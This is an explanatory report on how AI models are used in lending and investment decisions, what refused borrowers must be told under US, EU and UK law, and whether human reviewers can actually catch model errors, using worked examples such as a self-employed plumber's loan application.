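# Explaining AI-Driven Credit and Investment Decisions, and Testing Whether Human Reviewers Can Catch Their Errors

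## How AI enters lending and investment decisions, and where people check it

Credit scoring uses what a lender knows about applicants to rank them numerically by their chance of repayment. Lenders have used statistical scoring since the middle of the twentieth century, and many now use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a model learns patterns from past data. Wealth managers use related software to turn a client's answers into a proposed portfolio. More recently, both have begun using language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft the reasons for their decisions and recommendations. In several jurisdictions, the law entitles the borrower or investor to some explanation of the decision, and it often relies on an employee to check the software's output.

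In this report, *model output* means anything the AI system produces, such as a score, a recommendation to approve or refuse, a proposed portfolio, or a written text. An *explanation* is an account of why a particular output or decision came about. Whether the employee catches a wrong output depends a good deal on the stage at which they review it.

### A loan application

Suppose that a self-employed plumber asks an online lender for £10,000. The case is imaginary, though the arithmetic is ordinary scorecard arithmetic.

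The lender first collects data. The plumber fills in a form with their income, housing costs and the purpose of the loan. The lender buys a credit file from a bureau and, with permission, uses software to read a year of the plumber's bank transactions.

Next comes the score. A *scorecard*, the oldest kind of system in use, is a table of points: so many for years at the present address, so many off for a missed payment, so many off for each recent application for credit elsewhere. The lender's analysts choose the points so that the total tracks the odds of repayment. On this lender's scale, 600 points means that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and every further 20 points doubles the odds:

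score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

The plumber gets 572, which corresponds to odds of about 11 to 1, or roughly an 8% chance of default.

The cut-off depends on how much the lender earns or loses on each loan. If it earns £400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £6,000 on one that goes bad, it needs 15 good loans to cover each bad one, and odds of 15 to 1 correspond to a score of 580. This lender automatically approves applicants who score 600 or above and automatically refuses those below 560. It refers everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who decides individual cases, instead of applying a strict cut-off at 580.

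So an underwriter reviews the plumber's application, including the score, the factors that lowered it most, the bank statements and perhaps a memo summarising the case. The score alone suggests refusal. The underwriter can refuse the loan, ask for a tax return, offer a smaller loan, or approve the application anyway. A decision that departs from the model's output is called an *override*. The lender then tells the plumber the decision. In the United States, a refused applicant receives an *adverse action notice*, which gives the specific main reasons. If the plumber complains or appeals, a second employee may review the file.

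The referral band determines which mistakes an underwriter can catch. Suppose another applicant's correct score is 605. If a data error lowers it by 20 points, to 585, an underwriter reviews the file. If the bureau has mistakenly included a default by someone with the same name, and this lowers the score by 50 points, to 555, the lender refuses the loan automatically. Nobody reviews this larger mistake unless the lender also samples its automatic refusals or the applicant complains. Because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, the lender never gets a repayment record that could show the refusal was wrong.

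### Scorecards, machine-learning models and language models

A scorecard deducts the same number of points from every applicant for three recent credit applications, so anyone with the table can read off the reasons for a low score. A machine-learning scoring model usually can't be read this way. A gradient boosting machine, one common type, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Three recent applications may then barely lower the score of a salaried applicant with a long credit history but greatly lower another applicant's. Recovering the reasons takes separate methods, such as Shapley values, which divide a score among the inputs, or counterfactuals, which describe changes to the data that would have changed the decision.

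Such models are already at work in consumer credit. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, describes several banks that use gradient boosting or neural networks to approve or decline requests, particularly for credit cards and car loans. They often add "alternative data", meaning information outside the usual credit file, such as cash flow. (The final version of the report followed in October, as the Bank of Japan announced in *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).)

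A large language model generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, based on the instructions and documents it has received. In lending, it extracts figures from company accounts and drafts the narrative for whoever approves the loan. When the model is given a file and a credit score, that narrative can include a plausible reason for the score that played no part in calculating it.

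The FSB describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized businesses, which cut the time needed for a preliminary credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy and matched manual review at spotting inconsistencies and possible fraud in all the test cases. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. However, almost one extracted item in five could be wrong at that level of accuracy. The approvers' rating measures how useful they found the text, and the FSB gives no figure for how many of the wrong items they noticed.

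### An investment recommendation

A 58-year-old client with £200,000 to invest fills in a wealth manager's questionnaire about their goals, their income, when they will need the money, and how large a loss they could tolerate. Software converts the answers into a risk score, say 6 out of 10, and matches the score to a portfolio with 60% in shares. A second program picks the funds. A language model then drafts a letter explaining why the portfolio suits the client, and a human adviser reads the draft, edits it or leaves it unchanged, and signs it.

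If shares fell by 40% and everything else held its value, the client would lose 24%, or £48,000, and the adviser has to judge whether this client could live with that. Suppose the client mentioned by telephone last spring a plan to buy a flat for a daughter within eighteen months, which the questionnaire has no box for. The portfolio then follows correctly from the answers but is wrong for the client, and the letter, which draws on the same answers, will explain it fluently and consistently. The FSB warns of unsuitable recommendations of this sort where models rely on incomplete, outdated or badly calibrated data.

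The adviser in this example sees every recommendation, while the underwriter sees only the middle band. In a robo-advice service, where software deals with the client directly, there may be no adviser. The FSB notes that firms use AI in these services to profile clients, plan, and manage and rebalance portfolios. Investment also provides less feedback than lending on whether a decision was right. A default is some evidence that a loan was a mistake, but a loss doesn't show that a portfolio was unsuitable, and an unsuitable portfolio can do well for years.

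### What each audience needs an explanation for

If four recent credit applications lowered the plumber's score, three groups of people might want that explained, each for a different purpose.

The plumber wants to know what to contest or change. A broker may have made three of those applications in a single afternoon, which would give the plumber something to dispute. If all four are genuine, the sensible course is to wait six months. To help the plumber decide, the reason has to be true, specific and in ordinary language, but it need not describe the model.

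The underwriter, as case reviewer, has to decide whether this particular output is wrong. To do that, the underwriter needs the dates of the four applications, some idea of how much they moved the score, the documents behind the inputs, and any relevant information the model wasn't given. A list of reasons that would satisfy the plumber may help the underwriter very little, because it repeats the basis for the model's output without providing evidence to check it against.

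Model validators, who test models for the firm, and supervisors, the public authorities that oversee the firm, care less about the plumber than about the next fifty thousand applicants. They need to know whether recent credit applications predict default among the self-employed or whether the model picked up a coincidence in old data. Most of the difficulties that the FSB lists under explainability are of this kind: judging whether a model is conceptually sound, telling causes from correlations, finding bias, and noticing when performance drifts. Supervisors may get their own tools for this work. Project Noor, led by the Hong Kong centre of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, aims to build a prototype that would let them check which factors influenced a model's decision and how sensitive the decision is to change.

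### Four kinds of error

*Wrong input data* is the simplest kind of error. For example, the software reads the plumber's annual profit of £31,000 as £13,000. An underwriter who has the tax return can catch this in a minute by checking it.

With *faulty decision logic*, the system draws the wrong conclusion from correct data. For example, it might count the plumber's monthly transfers into a savings account as spending, and so find the loan unaffordable. If the lender has written down how to calculate affordability, a reviewer can redo the sum and compare. Many faults in a machine-learning model can't be checked this way, because there is no written standard. No rule sets how much an irregular income should count against a plumber, so someone has to judge whether the model weighs it too heavily, and a validator with thousands of past cases can judge that better than an underwriter with one.

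The memo can also *leave out relevant information*. The plumber missed two payments while in hospital and has since signed a year's contract with a housing association, but the model has no input for the hospital stay or the contract. Everything in the memo can still be correct, which probably makes this kind of error the hardest to catch from the output alone. If the contract is in the file, an underwriter who thinks to look for it can verify it. Thinking to look, and deciding how much the contract should count against two missed payments, take judgement.

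The last kind is a *breach of law or policy*. For example, the lender's rules cap debt repayments at 40% of income, and the system recommends a loan that would take the plumber to 46%. A reviewer can find that with a policy manual and a calculator. Other breaches are much harder to see. A model that marks down certain postcodes may discriminate unlawfully against an ethnic group that lives there, and no one can detect that by reading a single application file.

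### Formal and substantive review

A hypothetical underwriter at one lender gets 120 referrals in an eight-hour day, which leaves four minutes for each. She sees the score and the memo but not the bank statements, and she needs a manager's permission to override. An underwriter at another lender gets 20 referrals a day, with the documents attached, and has full authority to decide. Both lenders log the same three details for each case, namely a name, a time and a decision.

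The log proves that *formal review* took place, meaning that someone assigned to look at the output signed it off, whether or not looking could change anything. In *substantive review*, a person with the information, time, skill and authority to find wrong outputs actually finds and corrects a useful share of them. The second underwriter has the conditions for substantive review but may still miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. An underwriter who spends twenty-four minutes with the bank statements can make the same decision as one who spends four minutes without them. Only a count of errors caught and missed would show whether the review was substantive.

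The FSB similarly calls oversight meaningful when the people involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and contrasts this with box-ticking. Incentive is a useful addition, since an underwriter whose bonus depends on files closed per day has a reason not to look too hard. The FSB also lists the assumption that human involvement makes oversight effective among the misconceptions that weaken it. The usual labels do little to correct this assumption, because they describe a person's role in the process without specifying what that person catches. A "human in the loop" approves every decision, while a "human on the loop" steps in periodically or when needed, as at the plumber's lender, which refers only its uncertain cases.

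Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. A global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon summarises in *An eye on AI in financial services* goes further and finds "traditional manual oversight" a poor fit for the technology, partly because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Accountability determines who answers for a wrong refusal once it is discovered, but a person or system still has to discover it.

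### How common AI is, and how much checking firms report

The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The survey, published on 26 October 2026, found that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope changed between rounds.

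The 105 firms that completed the long version also answered questions about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal.

| What firms' AI agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

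No more than 9% of firms were using AI agents, or planned to within the coming year, for the most sensitive tasks, including executing trades and approving customer outcomes.

That 2026 figure of 2% is a share of firms, so it is not comparable with the 2% from the 2024 survey, which is a share of AI uses. The older figure appears in *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's draft impact assessment reports that 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making, which it defines as having no meaningful human involvement. But the 55% is not a count of decisions that no person meaningfully reviews, because the survey used a much looser definition. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, the figure covered uses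 with "some degree" of automated decision-making, and about a quarter of those were semi-autonomous systems that leave critical or ambiguous decisions to human oversight.

Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that firms in the 2026 survey rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of those systems, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built themselves, 24% claimed it for the ones they had bought, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts. A firm that doesn't understand a system it bought can hardly explain it to the underwriters who review its output.

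There is less data on how people check AI. The ICO cites 2024 government research on organisations across all sectors that had adopted AI. Of these, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many wrong outputs the checks stopped. The lender that allows four minutes a file could truthfully count itself among the 84%. In finance, DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the long survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

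## What a refused borrower must be told in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses someone credit to tell them why. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976 to race, religion, age and other grounds. Written reasons make it harder for a lender to hide a forbidden one, and may allow the applicant to correct a mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, writes and interprets Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules.

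### When the lender owes a notice

Suppose the plumber lives in Ohio and asks for $10,000. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B on adverse action notices, the lender must tell the plumber its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, so time the file then spends in an underwriter's queue counts towards the 30 days.

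A lender usually owes a borrower an adverse action notice because it has refused an application outright. If it instead offers a different amount and the borrower doesn't accept, it must send the notice within 90 days of making the offer, unless the offer letter already included it. A lender that takes adverse action on an existing account, such as cutting one customer's credit limit, must send notice within 30 days. A lender has also refused an application if it evaluates someone's details before they formally apply and tells them it would turn them down because of a past bankruptcy.

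The notice must normally be in writing, but it need not give the reasons. The lender can instead tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons, and must then supply them within 30 days of the request. If both sides take all the time allowed, including the lender's 30 days to send the notice, the applicant learns the reasons 120 days after completing the application.

A lender that lacks information can ask for it or refuse the application as incomplete. But if it had enough data and decided on the merits, it can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

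Businesses, including sole traders borrowing for their business, have a similar right, but the rules depend on their revenue. For those with revenue of $1 million or less, the rules are close to those for consumers, although the lender may announce the refusal orally. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days.

### What counts as a specific reason

The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones for the refusal. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant didn't meet the lender's internal standards or policies, or failed to reach a qualifying score. A score combines everything the model took into account, so an applicant who hears only that it was too low can't tell whether the cause was a missed payment or a credit bureau's mistake.

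The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit a principal factor. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the notice must list it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender has some freedom in how it identifies the main factors. It may, for instance, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed.

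However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. A lawful notice can therefore be just a list of four topics.

When a model and a person both take part, the reasons must come from whichever of them produced the refusal. If the application is refused on its score alone, the lender must give reasons from the factors in the score. If it passes on score and an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. The plumber's 572 fell in the middle band, where the score alone neither approves nor refuses an application, so a refusal there must give reasons from both the score and the underwriter's review. Someone at the lender therefore has to know what drove the score and how the underwriter assessed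 the file.

### The separate rules on credit scores

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the lender has used a credit bureau's report. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them.

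According to the CFPB commentary, a lender can't satisfy ECOA by sending only these key factors, even though they look very much like ECOA reasons. The key factors explain the score, while ECOA requires the reasons for the lender's decision, and the two can differ. Suppose high card balances lowered the plumber's bureau score, but the lender's own model rated the plumber lower because of overdrafts in the bank transactions. A plumber who saw only the key factors might spend a year paying off the cards and then be refused again.

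### One refusal, two notices

This imaginary refusal had four causes. Three came from the lender's model: recent applications for credit, days overdrawn, and the plumber's trade, which the model treats as risky. The fourth came from the underwriter, who calculated that the loan would raise debt repayments to 46% of income, above the lender's 40% cap.

| What drove the refusal | Non-compliant reason | Compliant reason |
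|---|---|---|
| Four recent applications for credit | Did not reach our qualifying score | Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report |
| 31 days overdrawn in the past year | Delinquent credit obligations with others | Number of days overdrawn on your bank account |
| The plumber's trade | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | Type of occupation |
| Repayments at 46% of income | Does not meet our lending policy | Excessive obligations in relation to income |

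The first and last of the non-compliant reasons are stock answers that Regulation B forbids. The overdraft line fails for a different reason. The checklist of common reasons on the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes delinquent obligations but not overdrafts, so an employee in a hurry might tick the closest match. The appendix states that this does not satisfy the law, and that the lender must add the real factor to the form or write it in under "other".

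The plumber can check or dispute the reasons on the compliant list, starting with the recent applications. A compliant list shows that the lender reported its reasons accurately, but those reasons may rest on a mistake. If the underwriter relied on a misread profit figure, "excessive obligations in relation to income" still accurately states why the lender refused.

### What the withdrawn circulars said about complex models

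The wording about the plumber's trade raises a problem that the CFPB addressed in two guidance documents. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that a lender still owes specific reasons even when its algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify them accurately. The notice rules apply equally to every credit decision, including those made with "black-box" models that the lender doesn't understand well enough to comply.

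The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers reasons that are too vague or only roughly right. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would likely be inadequate, even if the lender believes the profession matters because it predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops would likely need to give more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop or the kind of goods. The CFPB argued that people don't expect such data to affect their credit, so a vague phrase doesn't let them work out what happened.

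The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements that, by their own terms, imposed no legal requirements on lenders. Their main points came from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, which all remain in force. Appendix C still bars lenders from simply ticking the closest listed reason instead of giving the actual one, and the commentary on credit scoring still requires them to disclose a factor even if the applicant can't see its relevance. Neither the regulation nor the commentary has an exception for models that are hard to understand.

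Lenders and applicants no longer have the CFPB's view of the difficult cases. A lender could now argue that "income insufficient" is specific enough when its model penalised an occupation. That argument looks weak, since income and occupation are different factors and the commentary still requires the notice to describe the one that the model scored. The CFPB is less likely to raise that objection, but state attorneys general, other federal agencies and, under some of these laws, borrowers themselves can also bring cases.

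### What the 2026 rule removed

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a more contentious change, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. It removed the "effects test", or disparate-impact liability, from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

Suppose a model marks down childcare workers, most of whom are women. Under the old commentary, the lender might have had to show that this factor met a legitimate business need and that no less unequal method would have met it as well. Under the new commentary, the factor breaches ECOA only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for sex, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of their sex. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted the special credit programmes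 that for-profit lenders may run for disadvantaged groups.

The rule leaves the duty to give reasons unchanged. It amends sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9, which contains that duty. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, which trains and supports consumers' lawyers and opposes the rule, also lists adverse action notices among the parts left untouched. A lender must therefore still tell a refused childcare worker that "type of occupation" counted against her. She has less use for that information now, though, and the notice alone could never have shown that the factor disadvantages women more.

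The CFPB argues from the wording of ECOA that the statute does not allow disparate-impact claims. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other listed characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main employment and housing laws, but those laws contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and ECOA does not. The CFPB also worries that the threat of such claims pushes lenders to take race or sex into account when they design their policies, and deters them from trying new ones.

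NCLC answers that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it revised ECOA. A 1976 Senate committee report supports this, citing *Griggs* as a guide and telling courts and agencies that they were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Regulation B had included the effects test since 1977.

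The CFPB doesn't dispute the report's contents, but replies that Congress enacts statutes, not committee reports, and that legislative history can't supply words missing from the text. The consumer side's best precedent is probably the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act, which held that the Act covers disparate impact even though one of the provisions at issue also has no language about effects. The CFPB distinguishes that case by arguing that a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless Congress had assumed such liability, and that ECOA's exemptions don't imply this. The dispute therefore depends on how much a court will read into a short prohibition from its history and purpose. The present Supreme Court tends to put the text first, which favours the CFPB, although its opponents can point to five decades of practice.

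On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and the timetable for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027. The losing side will probably appeal.

Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and under many state laws for other credit. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the law firm Steptoe advises lenders that the risk has moved from federal supervisors to state enforcement and private lawsuits. One of its examples is a Massachusetts settlement that also provides the most detailed public account of how adverse action notices go wrong.

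### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

Earnest Operations is an online lender that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which is the settlement itself, gives the details.

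According to that document, employees who refused an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their education, including the rank of their school and the average default rate among its former students. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. When the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. Appendix C warns against choosing the closest listed reason in this situation, but the software gave employees no alternative.

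Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and the application went to an employee, who had to guess why the scoring model had refused it "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

The allegations about underwriters also count against the assumption that human discretion corrects a model. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters could allegedly override it themselves on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them, and Earnest had no set practice for recording exceptions. An underwriter could, for example, give better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm, on the theory that such careers lead to high incomes.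 Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

The Attorney General's Office also alleges that Earnest built a later model at least partly to replicate these earlier decisions. If so, the model reproduced the underwriters' habits, and a reviewer who compared its output with past practice would have found nothing wrong.

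The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for checking that each reason on every notice is accurate, which goes further than the wording of Regulation B. Earnest must also use interpretable models, control overrides, and keep records of underwriters' decisions for at least four years. The part of the case about school default rates relied on disparate impact under both ECOA and state law, and the federal argument would be harder to make from July 2026 onward. The allegations about inaccurate notices don't depend on disparate impact.

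### Reasons without a reviewer

The settlement regulates Earnest's underwriters only to the extent that Earnest uses them, and federal law takes the same approach. ECOA and Regulation B let the lender decide whether a person looks at an application. Regulation B's commentary treats automatic refusal as an ordinary way to decide. When a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that factor but does not need a person to confirm the result. Bank supervisors do expect experts to challenge a bank's models, but that expectation does not extend to individual refusals.

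States can require more. In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an act that covered lending among other uses of AI and let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 it postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. Lenders there should use the current statute, since the 2024 text is no longer reliable.

Elsewhere, a lender can usually refuse an applicant automatically because the applicant's credit file wrongly includes someone else's default, and still comply with the notice rules, as long as it lists the default among its reasons and makes the FCRA disclosures. The applicant is the first person with a real chance to notice the error, when they open the refusal letter.

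## What a refused borrower can demand in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Suppose the applicant whose credit file contains a stranger's default lives in Austria. The default lowers their score from the correct 605 to 555, and the lender's software refuses the loan. EU law gives the applicant the right to ask for an explanation, along with related rights to put their own case, contest the decision, and have a person review it. It has no direct equivalent of the American adverse action notice, which lists the principal reasons for a refusal.

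Three overlapping EU laws give a right of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. The Consumer Credit Directive covers consumer loans where software played any part in assessing the applicant. The AI Act covers decisions based on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, though lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether borrowers can use that right yet. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

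### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading authority on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the EU decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

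Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

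In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let CK understand how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score. The company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had met its obligation, so CK sued again.

The second court, the Administrative Court in Vienna, saw clear signs that the information CK had received was false. It described her credit standing as very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert wanted the company to give CK the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule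 in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

### Why neither the formula nor every step is enough

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. It based this mainly on the right's purpose, which is to help people use their Article 22 rights to contest an automated decision and give their point of view. They cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

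Because of the same purpose, a company can't just send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the computation. Neither is concise and intelligible enough. The lender in the earlier example could send its refused applicant the formula that turns odds of repayment into a score, but the formula wouldn't show what lowered the odds. If the lender used a gradient boosting model, a full account would run to hundreds of decision trees, with the stranger's default somewhere in them. Both answers would be accurate, but the applicant would probably not find the mistake from either.

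The explanation must at least let the person understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which isn't binding but fits the rest of the judgment. The complexity of its system doesn't excuse a company from this duty. The CFPB took the same position in its circular on black-box models, but it later withdrew the circular, whereas the Court's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

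For credit profiling, the Court suggested that a national court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, meaning one that tells a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, the lender could write: "Without the default on your credit file, you would have scored 605. We approve applications automatically from 600." Someone who has never defaulted would then know to dispute that record.

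But the lender chooses which change to describe. Fifteen more years at the same address might also have raised the score to 600. A letter that mentioned only the address would be accurate and intelligible but would hide the default. The Court said that a national court *could* accept a counterfactual, so a lender can't assume that any true one will be enough.

The applicant can also find the default through Article 15, which separately entitles people to see the personal data a company holds about them so that they can check it. CK could use that right to obtain the credit profile the phone operator had relied on. The Court also held that, if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one. Even a clear explanation of a favourable score doesn't satisfy the GDPR if that score played no part in the refusal.

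### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access to their data where this would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a member state to fix the outcome in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the applicant may see. The weighing should not leave the applicant with nothing.

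This also partly answers the Vienna court's worry that a company could invent its explanation, because a judge who receives the formula and the values can compare them with what the company told CK. An applicant who can't check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the output, can therefore sometimes get someone else to check it. CK did not win a general right to the expert's list, and the formula alone would not have been a proper explanation for her.

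That depends on the applicant's persistence. CK won her ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Few people would go that far over a phone contract, so a lender's false explanations could easily go unnoticed unless the lender or its supervisor tests them.

### What the GDPR right may leave out

The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic behind decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit bureau's score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was the phone operator that had refused her.

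The self-employed plumber, whose application went to an underwriter because of a score of 572, is in a weaker position. If the underwriter really examined the file and made the decision, the lender can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that it doesn't have to explain the model's logic. The plumber can reply that the article requires companies to provide this information "at least" for solely automated decisions, which leaves room for others, but the Court's judgment concerns only solely automated ones. A lender that reviews its refusals carefully may therefore have to explain less under the GDPR than one that lets the software decide.

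The GDPR itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider package on digital law. According to Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), a European Parliament committee had not yet decided on the amendments in August 2026, and more negotiation was likely.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

For consumer loans, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) fills most of this gap. Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a plumber borrowing for a family kitchen could use it even though an underwriter made the final decision.

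The article gives consumers a right to human intervention. This right lets them require the lender to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay, but it doesn't have to give its reasons at this stage. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. European consumers who ask can get a second look at the decision and an explanation, which should cover how the automated part worked as well as the reasons for the refusal. An American notice must give the reasons or offer to supply them, but it need not explain how the automated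 part worked.

Article 18 also sets standards for the assessment itself, which give the consumer something to argue from:

- The lender must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other circumstances, and verify it appropriately.
- It can't use social networks as an external source, or sensitive categories of data such as health.
- It can't rely exclusively on credit history.
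- It must document both its procedure and the information it used.

If software has misread the plumber's annual profit, the plumber can point to a breach of the duty to use accurate information, and the reviewer can settle the matter by checking the tax return. But a lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, so the reviewer can't reverse a refusal out of sympathy, only by correcting or completing the assessment.

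The article is much less specific about the review. It sets no deadline, doesn't require a different employee from the one who refused the loan, and doesn't list what the reviewer must look at. The review is part of a human intervention that consumers are entitled to obtain. A lender could still argue that it may decline a review because the article lets consumers "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review, though this argument would be weak. The more realistic danger is that an employee who has four minutes and no bank statements confirms the refusal, and the lender records this as a completed review.

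### Whether the directive applies yet

An EU directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that the states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws and had to apply them from 20 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The old directive lapsed that day, but it still governs earlier credit agreements, according to Bandini (2023) in *European Union*.

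Progress towards those dates was uneven. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France and Slovakia as having fully written the directive into national law, with France finishing in September 2025. On 20 November 2025, the day of the deadline, Malta's regulator published a circular on the revision of its rules, according to Chambers' *Malta's Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*. In Ireland, A&L Goodbody's *Consumer Credit Directive 2 (CCD2)* (2026) warned lenders in May that they still had to step up their preparations.

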